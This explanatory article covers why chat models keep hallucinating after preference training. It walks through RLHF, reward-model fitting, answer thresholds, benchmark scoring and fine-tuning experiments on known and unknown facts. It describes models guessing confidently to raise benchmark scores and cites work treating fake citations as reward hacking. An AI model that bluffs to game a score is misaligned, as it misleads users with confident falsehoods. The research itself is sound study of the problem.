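# Why ChatGPT-style models still hallucinate after preference training

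## How chat models are trained, and when guessing pays

Chat models such as ChatGPT are large language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting it a small piece at a time. When asked for a date of birth, a court ruling or the title of a dissertation, a chat model sometimes invents one, in the same confident tone it uses for facts. These inventions, which researchers call hallucinations, have drawn a lot of attention since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

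Developers ask people to compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce the kind of answer people preferred. If those people care about truthfulness, this training should in theory reduce confident falsehoods. Yet the strongest models of late 2026 still produce them. Three explanations go back to a talk that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave at the University of California, Berkeley, on 19 April 2023. A model may guess because it lacks the knowledge. The scoring system that developers build from human comparisons may penalize wrong answers by the wrong amount. Or the people making the comparisons may be mistaken about which answer is true.

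### Hallucination, abstention and calibration

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in the autumn. These answers are hallucinations because each date is plausible and the model offered it as fact. Gibberish would be a different kind of error, and a made-up date in a short story that a user had asked for would not be presented as fact. Some researchers use a narrower definition. A study of summarisation, for instance, may count only information in a summary that is missing from the source text, so its figures do not transfer directly to questions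 about the world.

Abstention means replying "I don't know" or otherwise declining to assert an answer. It was the right response to the birthday question. A model can also take a middle course and give a less specific answer. "Sometime in autumn" is safer than "September 30" and still somewhat useful.

Calibration is agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A weather forecaster, for example, is calibrated at 70% if it rains on 70 of the 100 days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. A forecaster who gave the yearly average chance of rain every morning would also be calibrated, even though she would not be well informed. A model with a well-calibrated 30% confidence in a date may either state the date without hedging or abstain, depending on its later training.

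Words like "know" and "guess" are shorthand when applied to a program. In the loose sense common in this literature, a model knows a fact if it reliably gives that fact when asked, and it guesses if it gives a specific answer that has a substantial chance of being wrong. The three different birthdays suggest the model was guessing.

### From web text to a chat assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers split a very large body of text, much of it from the web, into tokens (words or parts of words). They then adjust the model so that it assigns a high probability to each token given the ones before it. Errors are measured by a logarithmic loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Accurate probabilities minimise this loss. If a certain continuation follows in half of all cases, a model that gives it a probability of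 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69, the lowest possible, while a model that gives it 0.9 has an average loss of 1.20. Schulman drew the same conclusion in a 2024 interview with Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, saying that a pretrained model comes out well calibrated because it has to put a probability on everything.

This kind of calibration does not prevent hallucination. A model that has no information about somebody's birthday and has to continue a sentence beginning "She was born on" does best by spreading its probability over all the dates of the year. But it has to write a single date, and one drawn from that spread will be wrong about 364 times out of 365. Kalai and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which errors follow from fitting a model to the distribution of language even if the training text contains no errors. They also stress that the result covers only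 pretrained models. A system that answered a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. So the later stages of training could in principle remove the errors that pretraining introduces.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is one of the fullest public descriptions of those later stages. It documents InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, and Schulman is a co-author. The team started with GPT-3, a pretrained model that continued text well but had no particular tendency to answer questions. They hired about 40 contractors as labellers, chosen through a screening test.

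In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the labellers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The objective is the same as in pretraining, but the text is a much smaller and better collection. One limitation, which Goldberg (2023) points out in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, is that demonstrations provide only positive feedback. They give the model answers to copy but never show it that one of its own answers was bad.

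Negative feedback comes from comparisons between answers. For each of some 33,000 prompts, a labeller ranked between four and nine answers from the model. Ranking K answers produces K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36. Labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues regard as quite high for the task. Where they disagreed, one cannot tell from the data whether one labeller missed an error or the two had different tastes.

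The team used these rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. They started from the fine-tuned language model, replaced its final layer, and fitted it so that the gap between two answers' scores matches the log odds that a labeller would prefer one to the other (the Bradley-Terry model). Because the fit depends only on these gaps, adding 10 to every score would change nothing, so the team had to set the zero point by hand. They chose the average score of the labellers' own demonstrations. During evaluations, labellers also separately marked whether an answer contained a hallucination, but the reward model's training loss used only the comparisons.

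The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model receives a prompt, with no human answer attached, and writes a response. The reward model scores the whole response with one number, and an algorithm called PPO adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more probable. InstructGPT went through this with about 31,000 prompts. Left to itself, the process would drift towards odd text that happens to score well, because the reward model is reliable only on answers resembling those it has seen. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. For a prompt x and a response y, the quantity that training maximises is, on average,

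r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y | x) is the response's probability under the model in training, π₀(y | x) is its probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If training has made a response ten times as probable, the penalty is β times log 10, or about 2.3β. The whole procedure, from comparisons to reinforcement learning, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

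Two alternatives to RLHF come up often. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons but no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It adjusts the chat model directly, making preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, relative to the starting model. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) presents the second alternative, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, alongside RLHF. This method replaces the labellers' judgment with a check against a known solution, which is possible for a sum or for a program that comes with tests.

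Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows at least occasionally. If a model never writes "I don't know", no labeller can prefer that answer. Goldberg suggests some supervised training on abstentions before reinforcement learning, but warns that the model may then learn to abstain too often.

### Schulman's account of what remains

Schulman led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT, according to Manke, who interviewed him for Berkeley News during his visit. The title of his talk, "RL and Truthfulness – Towards TruthGPT", refers to a truthful chatbot that Elon Musk was then proposing to build. The technology news site The Decoder published a detailed summary of the talk, not a transcript, so the wording and order of the causes may partly be the reporter's.

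According to The Decoder, Schulman divided hallucinations into two types. The first is pattern completion, in which a model may continue in the expected form without signalling uncertainty, accept a false premise in the question, or stay consistent with its own earlier mistake. A user who asks in which year Einstein won his second Nobel Prize might get a year, because a year normally follows such a question. The second type is the wrong guess, in which the model has some basis for its answer but the answer is false. Examples of how to challenge a premise or express doubt should help with pattern completion, but wrong guesses raise the harder problem of deciding when an answer is too risky to give.

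Schulman proposed a remedy that used both training stages. Supervised fine-tuning would show the model how to express uncertainty, question a premise and admit an error. It would not show the model when to do these things, because the people who write the demonstrations do not know what the model knows. For the same reason, he argued, demonstrations that contain facts the model lacks may teach it to make things up. Reinforcement learning would then teach what he called the behavioural boundaries, meaning which questions to answer and which to decline.

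The explanations for why hallucinations remain are, in effect, reasons why that line ends up in the wrong place. One is that the model lacks the knowledge and can do no better than guess. Another is that, according to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI's reward model predicted which of two answers people would think better, but gave no effective signal of how much better, or how much more correct, it was. Labellers also make errors, for example because they lack the information to verify a claim. Schulman added that RLHF at the time relied on human approval alone, on "what's convincing, what sounds right".

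Treating these as three rival explanations simplifies the talk somewhat. The summary lists guessing as a type of hallucination, and the other two as obstacles to training it away, along with the difficulty of judging long answers that mix truth and error. All three could easily occur in the same model, but they make different predictions. For example, if faulty labels were the only cause, exact checking of answers would fix the problem.

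### The answer threshold

What reinforcement learning should produce depends on the rewards for three outcomes: a right answer, an abstention and a wrong answer. Let a be the gap in reward between a right answer and abstaining, and b the gap between abstaining and a wrong answer. If abstaining earns R, a right answer earns R + a and a wrong one R − b. A model that answers with probability p of being right can expect

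p(R + a) + (1 − p)(R − b) = R + pa − (1 − p)b

Abstaining earns R for certain. Answering therefore pays when pa exceeds (1 − p)b, which rearranges to

p > b / (a + b)

The right-hand side is the answer threshold. It does not depend on R, and doubling both a and b leaves it unchanged, so it depends only on the ratio of the penalty for error to the gain from being right. The table below shows how the threshold changes when a is fixed at 1. The last column gives the expected gain over abstaining for a model that is 60% likely to be right.

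| Penalty b | Answer threshold | Gain from answering at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 |

The derivation doesn't require the model to deliberate about its odds. On questions where a model's guesses are right 30% of the time, guessing earns 0.3 more on average than abstaining if b is 0, so training will strengthen guessing. If b is 1, guessing earns 0.4 less, so training will strengthen abstention, provided the model has some internal feature that distinguishes these questions from easier ones.

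The top row of the table shows a binary reward, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Guessing is then worthwhile whenever there is any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an exam with no deduction for wrong answers, on which a sensible student leaves nothing blank. They examined ten widely used language model benchmarks and found that nine use binary grading, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point rubric under which an abstention may score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. In that case b is negative, and even an answer that is sure to be wrong can score higher than an abstention.

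Binary grading can distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models each know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. On the other 400, the first abstains and the second guesses, with a 20% success rate. Under binary grading, the guesser wins by 680 to 600, despite giving 320 wrong answers while the abstainer gives none. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, the guesser drops to 360 and the abstainer stays at 600. With a penalty of a quarter of a point they tie, because the success rate above which guessing raises the expected score is then exactly 20%.

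A ternary reward assigns fixed values to three outcomes, with a correct answer highest, abstention in the middle and a wrong answer lowest. Goldberg sketched one in his commentary on Schulman's talk (very high for correct, medium-low for abstaining, strongly negative for wrong) and added that it is hard to get right. Kalai and colleagues instead derive the penalty from the threshold. They propose that each test question state a confidence target t, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a deduction of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. Putting a = 1 and b = t/(1 − t) into the formula gives back t. For a target of 0.75 the deduction is 3 points; the paper gives 2, apparently by mistake, which would correspond to a threshold of two thirds. They concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does in practice, but that this harm varies too much between users and applications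 for a general test to capture. For example, a question about drug doses calls for a different threshold from a pub quiz question.

Even with the correct rewards, a model can go on guessing if it started out answering nearly every question and the penalty for drift kept it close to that starting point. Suppose that the model either answers or abstains, and that training reaches the optimum of the penalised objective. By a standard result, the odds of answering then equal the starting model's odds multiplied by exp(g/β), where g is the expected gain from answering. Suppose also that the starting model abstains on only 1 question in 100, that a = b = 1, and that its guesses on some class of questions succeed 30% of the time, so that g is −0.4. With β at 0.1, the odds of answering fall from 99 to 1 to about 1.8 to 1, so the trained model still answers nearly two thirds of these questions, though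 abstaining would earn a higher expected reward. With β at 0.02, it almost always abstains.

Each explanation from the talk corresponds to a different part of the inequality. Missing knowledge lowers p. A reward model fitted to rankings may get the ratio of b to a wrong, which makes the threshold too low or too high. When a labeller mistakes a false answer for a true one, that answer receives the reward for being right, which reduces the effective penalty for guessing.

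### How often current models hallucinate

A measured hallucination rate depends heavily on the questions asked and on how the test treats abstentions. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, is useful because it counts abstentions separately. It has 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law, health, business and engineering, so error rates on it will probably be higher than in everyday use. According to Artificial Analysis, its main index adds points for correct answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and does not penalise abstentions. The index runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. In the formula, this corresponds to a = b = 1 and a threshold of one half.

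In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the benchmark. In its strongest setting it answered 67% of questions correctly, and Artificial Analysis gave it an index of 43. If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered the remaining 9%. So when it did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one roughly three times in four. If it had abstained in all those cases, its index would have been 67. The separate hallucination rate needs equal care, because the lowest on the same listing, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declines almost everything.

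Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which the company began releasing to a limited group of users in late autumn 2026, appears to have answered fewer questions correctly than Claude Fable 5.1 but given far fewer false answers. The comparison is inexact because the benchmark has changed version since the September results. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the model leads version 1.1 with an index of 54. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives 4.2% as the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. That rate is probably a share of the questions the model failed to answer correctly. If so, the two figures imply that it got about 56% right and 2% wrong, and declined or partly answered 42%. If the rate is a share of all questions, the split is nearer 58%, 4% and 38%.

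## Guessing when the knowledge is missing

A model that lacks a fact could abstain, so missing knowledge alone does not explain why it makes a false statement. Pretraining explains why models trained on much of the web still lack so many facts. Researchers attribute models' guessing to the human-written answers they learn to imitate and to the tests developers use to judge them.

### Why pretraining leaves gaps

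Some gaps in a model's knowledge are easy to explain without theory. If nobody has put a person's birthday on the web, a model can't learn it from web text. Kalai and colleagues derived their more general result, which covers every kind of error, by comparing writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them.

For the recognition task, imagine a pile of plausible statements. Half are true and come from the training text, and the other half are falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can sort this pile after a fashion, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are |E| plausible falsehoods in all, the rule is to accept a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and to reject it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that any model, whatever its design, then satisfies

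error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model writes a falsehood, and the misclassification rate is the share of the pile that the rule sorts wrongly. |V| is the number of valid statements, so |V|/|E| is tiny when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training text those statements make up.

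Both kinds of misclassification contribute to the factor of 2. A falsehood that the model accepts makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the pile, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. If true statements that the model rejects make up a tenth of the pile, they make up a fifth of the training text, because only half the pile comes from the training text. A calibrated model must then also assign about a fifth of its probability to statements it rejects. True statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that, since each rejected statement has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The rest goes to falsehoods.

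The bound is nearly exact for a single unknown birthday. One date is right and 364 are wrong, and a model with no information gives each a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date, including the right one, and misclassifies half the examples. With δ at zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

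Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because its loss rewards calibration. That leaves the misclassification rate, which depends on whether there is a pattern to learn. Spelling follows rules, so a model can recognise a misspelling that was never in its training text, but birthdays follow no rules that would let it recognise a wrong date in the same way.

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate from the training text alone. It is roughly the share of facts that appear there exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The facts that appear once are used to estimate how many never appeared, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing, so the result does not mean that the model forgets whatever it saw only once. For example, if one in five birthday notices in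 a large archive concerns a person who appears nowhere else in it, then about one in five new notices will concern someone who is not in the archive.

The exact statement has correction terms here too. Write s for the share that appears once and N for the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With s at 20% and δ at zero, the floor for birthdays is about 7.7% with a million training examples and about 18.9% with a billion, so the round figure of 20% is right only for very large collections. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated learner that memorises all its training text can reduce its error rate to about s, so the floor is close to the best possible. The theorem assumes that questions arrive in the same proportions as in the training text, so people will meet fewer errors than it predicts if they mostly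 ask about celebrities, and more if they ask about their neighbours.

A model's missing knowledge may also include facts that appeared repeatedly in its training text but that it still cannot reproduce. Models are notorious for inventing references to books and articles. Yet Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version of the paper, point out that researchers publicise their work, so most titles ought to appear many times in the training text. The share that appears only once should therefore be low, as should the floor it sets on the error rate. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

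Missing knowledge also has to include things that the model represents badly. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as chunks such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spells the word letter by letter and answers correctly.

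Longer reasoning therefore fills some knowledge gaps, and a search engine fills many more. But when a search finds nothing, the model again has to guess or abstain.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

A language model could avoid stating falsehoods by always saying "I don't know", as Santosh Vempala, who worked on the bound with Kalai and colleagues, pointed out in a December 2025 talk. The bound allows for this through its last term, the calibration term δ. Without that term, it would seem to prove that language models must hallucinate. Suppose the training text always answers a birthday question with a date, and the model always abstains. The model then puts all its probability on a response that never occurs in the text, so δ is 1 and the bound drops below zero.

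A model can therefore escape the bound if it stops reproducing the proportions of its training text. Later training can cause this, even in a small model. In OpenAI's post announcing the paper, Kalai and colleagues give the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can decline every question in that language, while a model that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer each one.

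Some researchers still hold that hallucination is unavoidable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that fundamental limits and flaws in the data guarantee some baseline rate, which bad incentives then raise. The disagreement is partly about which kind of system is meant. A model that must answer every question will get some wrong because it has no access to some of the answers, whereas one that may abstain can avoid these errors by answering fewer questions. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. Hallucination is avoidable in principle, but the proof does not establish how many right answers a useful model would have to give up.

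### What a model learns from people who know more

Schulman's explanation of the guessing begins with supervised fine-tuning. According to The Decoder, he pictured a pretrained model as containing a kind of knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it to read answers off that graph. One training example might ask for the genre of Star Wars and give the answer "Sci-Fi". The model already has this fact, so it learns only to state what it knows. Another might ask for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the answer, *Solo*, was not in the pretraining text, the example teaches the model to produce a name that is missing from its graph, even though the labeller's answer is correct. Schulman added that incorrect answers in the training data could instead lead a model to withhold information.

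Goldberg argues that training a model on a question it cannot answer can have two results, neither of them good. The model may memorise that one answer, which does little harm but also little to improve its answers to questions outside the training set, which is the point of fine-tuning. Or it may generalise and learn to make answers up. He concludes that supervised training on factual questions "teaches the model to lie". This does not apply to tasks such as summarising a supplied text, because the answer is in the text.

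Both men expected small models trained to copy ChatGPT's answers, a popular shortcut in 2023, to learn to make up facts, because they would lack many of the facts in those answers. Goldberg added that these models would also learn to abstain on questions they could answer but ChatGPT could not.

Several commenters on Goldberg's post were unconvinced. One argued that the reasoning works only if fine-tuning adjusts the last few layers and leaves the stored facts alone. If fine-tuning updates all the weights, the Han Solo example adds a fact, as pretraining would, and nobody claims that pretraining on true sentences teaches a model to lie. Another called the argument "handwavy" and pointed out that the fine-tuned model in the InstructGPT results hallucinated less than the base model. That result is compatible with the argument, since fine-tuning could reduce hallucination overall even if some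 of its examples encourage it, but he was right to ask for direct evidence.

### Experiments with known and unknown facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled test on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They used simple questions built from a public database, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They collected 170 answers to each question, using ten different prompts, and classed a fact as unknown to the model if none of the answers was correct. About 36% of the facts were unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

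The model learned the unknown facts far more slowly than the known ones. When the team stopped training at the point of best performance, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown examples had done almost no harm, because the model had absorbed few of them. After 50 passes it had absorbed them all, and accuracy was lower. The relationship was close to linear. With k for the known examples that the model had fitted, as a share of the whole training set, and u for the unknown ones,

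accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u (in per cent)

By this formula, a model should score about 44% after fitting an entirely known training set and about 29% after fitting an entirely unknown one.

Accuracy fell even on secure facts, those that the original model had got right with all ten prompts. After fine-tuning on unknown facts alone, accuracy on secure facts was 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes. After fine-tuning on secure facts alone, it stayed above 98%. Some of the damage carried over to types of question that were absent from the training set.

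These numbers support Schulman's conjecture less directly than they seem to. He predicted that a model would learn to answer where it has no knowledge, but most of the extra errors are on questions the model used to get right. The extra errors also can't come from extra attempts, because the fine-tuned models in this comparison answered every question. Gekhman and colleagues took the spread of errors to other types of question as a sign that the model had learned to answer without knowledge, but forgetting could produce the same pattern.

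Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish between these possibilities in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They first reproduced the effect in newer open models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. They trained the smallest Qwen model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When they trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed high and ended at about 96%.

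Kaplan and colleagues then trained models on made-up facts about fictional cities, giving the cities either plausible names such as Bergadena or codes such as Loc_fcfb42. The plausible names did more harm as the number of new facts grew, while the codes did almost none, even with a million new facts. If the harm came from a habit of answering without knowledge, it should have been the same in both cases. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the main cause is interference, in which new facts disturb stored facts about similar things. A model that has learned that Bergadena is in Greece starts to make mistakes about Milan. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a related finding from earlier work, that names a model has just learned as answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

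The commenter who trusted in updating all the weights was right that this adds the new facts, since the Qwen model learned about 95% of them in these experiments, but it also lowers accuracy on the old ones. When Kaplan and colleagues allowed training to change only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, the model learned just 1% of the new facts and kept an accuracy of 93% on the old ones. When they penalized the model for drifting away from the predictions of an earlier snapshot of itself, its accuracy on the old facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and it learned nearly as many new facts as it had without the penalty.

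The effect is smaller with ordinary training data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. Accuracy on a held-out set of facts rose at first, then fell 7.4 points from its peak, ending 2.6 points below where it started. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites controlled studies that found the same kind of harm in long answers and in individual claims within instruction data. Forgetting during fine-tuning is therefore a source of hallucinations, but probably a modest one in a short, well-managed training run.

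Kaplan and colleagues counted only errors on questions the model could answer before fine-tuning. Schulman's argument is about the questions it could not answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested that case in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They proposed that a model can reduce its loss on unfamiliar training questions by learning what answers to such questions tend to look like, without learning the answers themselves. It would then make the same kind of blind guess whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

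To check this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. The correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D for familiar questions, but were always B or C for unfamiliar ones. When tested on new questions, the model still favoured the right letter on familiar ones. The less familiar the question, the closer its answers came to an even split between B and C.

They also fine-tuned the model on three versions of a trivia dataset. When the unfamiliar questions came with their correct answers, the model increasingly gave false answers to new unfamiliar questions. When those questions came with "I don't know", it increasingly abstained. The third version used "I don't know" for the same share of examples, but regardless of whether the questions were familiar. The model then abstained at a similar rate on easy and hard questions.

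This is good evidence for Schulman's argument. Training on correct answers from people who knew more than the model taught it to make things up, and the remedy was to train it to answer "I don't know" to the right questions. Gekhman and colleagues measured the downside of this remedy. They took a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". The table shows the results at the early stopping point. They report that the model trained on the relabelled set answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right, and the table's shares for that set are calculated from these figures.

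| Training answers for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36% | 22% | 41% |

Relabelling reduced wrong answers by about 35 points and right answers by 7. It also largely protected the model from the damage of long training. After 50 passes, accuracy on the questions the model answered was still 61.8%.

In both relabelling experiments, models abstained selectively on questions they had not been trained on, and in the one by Kang and colleagues, they abstained more often as questions became less familiar. That would be hard to explain if nothing inside the model varied with how much it knew, though how reliable that internal signal is remains a separate question. The results weigh against part of the case that hallucination is inevitable. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a rebuttal of OpenAI's thesis, argues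 that a language model has no mechanism for detecting that it lacks grounds for an answer. On this view, abstention is just another string of words that certain contexts trigger, and better incentives cannot remove hallucination at its source.

Relabelling requires finding out what the model knows, which Schulman's labellers could not do. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million model runs to classify their dataset. Developers have nonetheless adopted the principle. Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta aligned the fine-tuning examples for its Llama 3 models with what the models had learned in pretraining.

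### Tests that give no credit for abstaining

Goldberg expected reinforcement learning to stop models from inventing answers, because such answers are usually wrong and would score badly in the long run. Kalai and colleagues argue that this has not fully worked because developers select and tune their models for tests that don't penalize invented answers.

In OpenAI's announcement, Kalai and colleagues compare two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but its 51 additional attempts per hundred questions produced only 2 more right answers and 49 more wrong ones. Deducting a twentieth of a point from the score for each error would reverse the ranking.

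The comparison illustrates the incentive but does not show that it shaped either model, because the two differ in many ways besides their willingness to abstain. One developer did accept slightly lower accuracy in return for far fewer errors when most benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining, so developers can evidently resist the pressure.

Kalai and colleagues also surveyed ten benchmarks and found that nine used binary grading. They took most of the ten from two leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, and added SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. GPQA and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice tests with no option for "I don't know". SWE-bench counts the software repairs that work, so a model that gives up scores the same as one that submits a broken repair. Humanity's Last Exam reports how well calibrated models are, but its main figure is accuracy. Some of the benchmarks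 use another language model as the grader, and such graders sometimes accept long answers that are wrong, which increases the incentive to bluff.

The survey is weaker evidence than its count suggests. IFEval, for example, checks whether a model follows instructions such as writing a summary without commas. "I don't know" would be an odd response to that, and the scoring seems unlikely to teach a model to invent a birthday. The survey also dates from mid-2025. Since then, AA-Omniscience has begun to deduct points for errors, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 has used a net score that does the same.

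A bigger weakness is that Kalai and colleagues do not measure how benchmark scoring influences training. Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical" in his talk, and OpenAI concedes in its post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". In the proposed indirect route, developers compare candidate models, training data and techniques, and keep whatever raises the headline scores. There is some evidence that the scoring rule has the expected effect if it does reach training. In a small reinforcement learning experiment, Kang and colleagues found that Llama 2 guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining was penalized as much as an error, and abstained when the penalty for abstaining was smaller.

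*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) criticizes Kalai and colleagues for naming both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes of hallucination without separating them empirically. It compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model can retrieve about equally little in both cases, but the honest response differs, so missing knowledge alone should not make the model behave differently.

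The peer-reviewed version of the paper adds an experiment on one step in the chain, the choice of techniques. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple method for reducing hallucination on four leading models of late 2025. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows the results, with the shares of wrong answers calculated from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty.

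| Model | Right, without → with the method | Wrong, without → with the method |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The method reduced errors in all four models, by two thirds in three of them. It also reduced accuracy in all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. This shows that judging models by accuracy alone can discourage developers from using a realistic technique for reducing errors, though not that any developer has rejected one for this reason.

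Kalai and colleagues then repeated the test with the scoring rule written into each question, as they propose for stated confidence targets. The method improved every model's score at every penalty. For a penalty of zero, where the model is told always to guess, they adapted the method so that the model picks the better of its two answers. When the rule is stated, a model that can adjust its caution can do well at every penalty. They want existing benchmarks to adopt such rules because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test. They acknowledge, as a drawback, that real users rarely say how sure they want the model to be.

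Telling the models the scoring rule also changed their behaviour, without retraining or a consistency check. With a penalty of one point per error, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question mentioned the penalty, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. At least some of their wrong answers were therefore guesses that the models could withhold when told that errors lose points, and missing knowledge alone does not explain them. But with stated penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain on every question.

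## Why a ranking does not set the right penalty for a wrong answer

In ordinary preference training, questions don't include a penalty for wrong answers, so the reward model has to supply it. According to The Decoder's summary, Schulman complained that a reward model based on rankings gives no effective signal of how much better one answer is than another.

Suppose every labeller ranks a right answer above "I don't know", and "I don't know" above a wrong answer. The model should answer when its confidence exceeds b / (a + b), where a is how much better a right answer is than "I don't know" and b is how much worse a wrong answer is. The ranking shows that a and b are both positive but doesn't fix their ratio, so the threshold could be 1% or 99%. However, developers fit numerical scores to the rankings, and the gaps between those scores set a penalty for errors, whether or not anyone intended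 it.

### From comparisons to scores

The usual fitting rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(labeller prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The logistic function σ turns any gap into a probability. A gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means that 73% of labellers prefer A, and a gap of 3 means that 95% do. To fit the scores, developers minimise a loss for each comparison:

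loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the chosen answer already scores 3 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.05. If it scores 3 points lower, the loss is about 3.05, and training strongly raises its score relative to the rejected answer's.

Now suppose that many labellers compare A with B, and a share q of them prefer A. For a gap d, the average loss is

−q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d)

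The slope of this expression is σ(d) − q, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = q, which gives

d = ln[q / (1 − q)]

The fitted gap is therefore the log odds of the preference. It is 1.10 if 75% of labellers prefer A, 2.20 if 90% do, and 4.60 if 99% do. Taken literally, Schulman's claim is too strong, because this kind of reward model does assign a size to each difference, although that size measures how consistently labellers agree.

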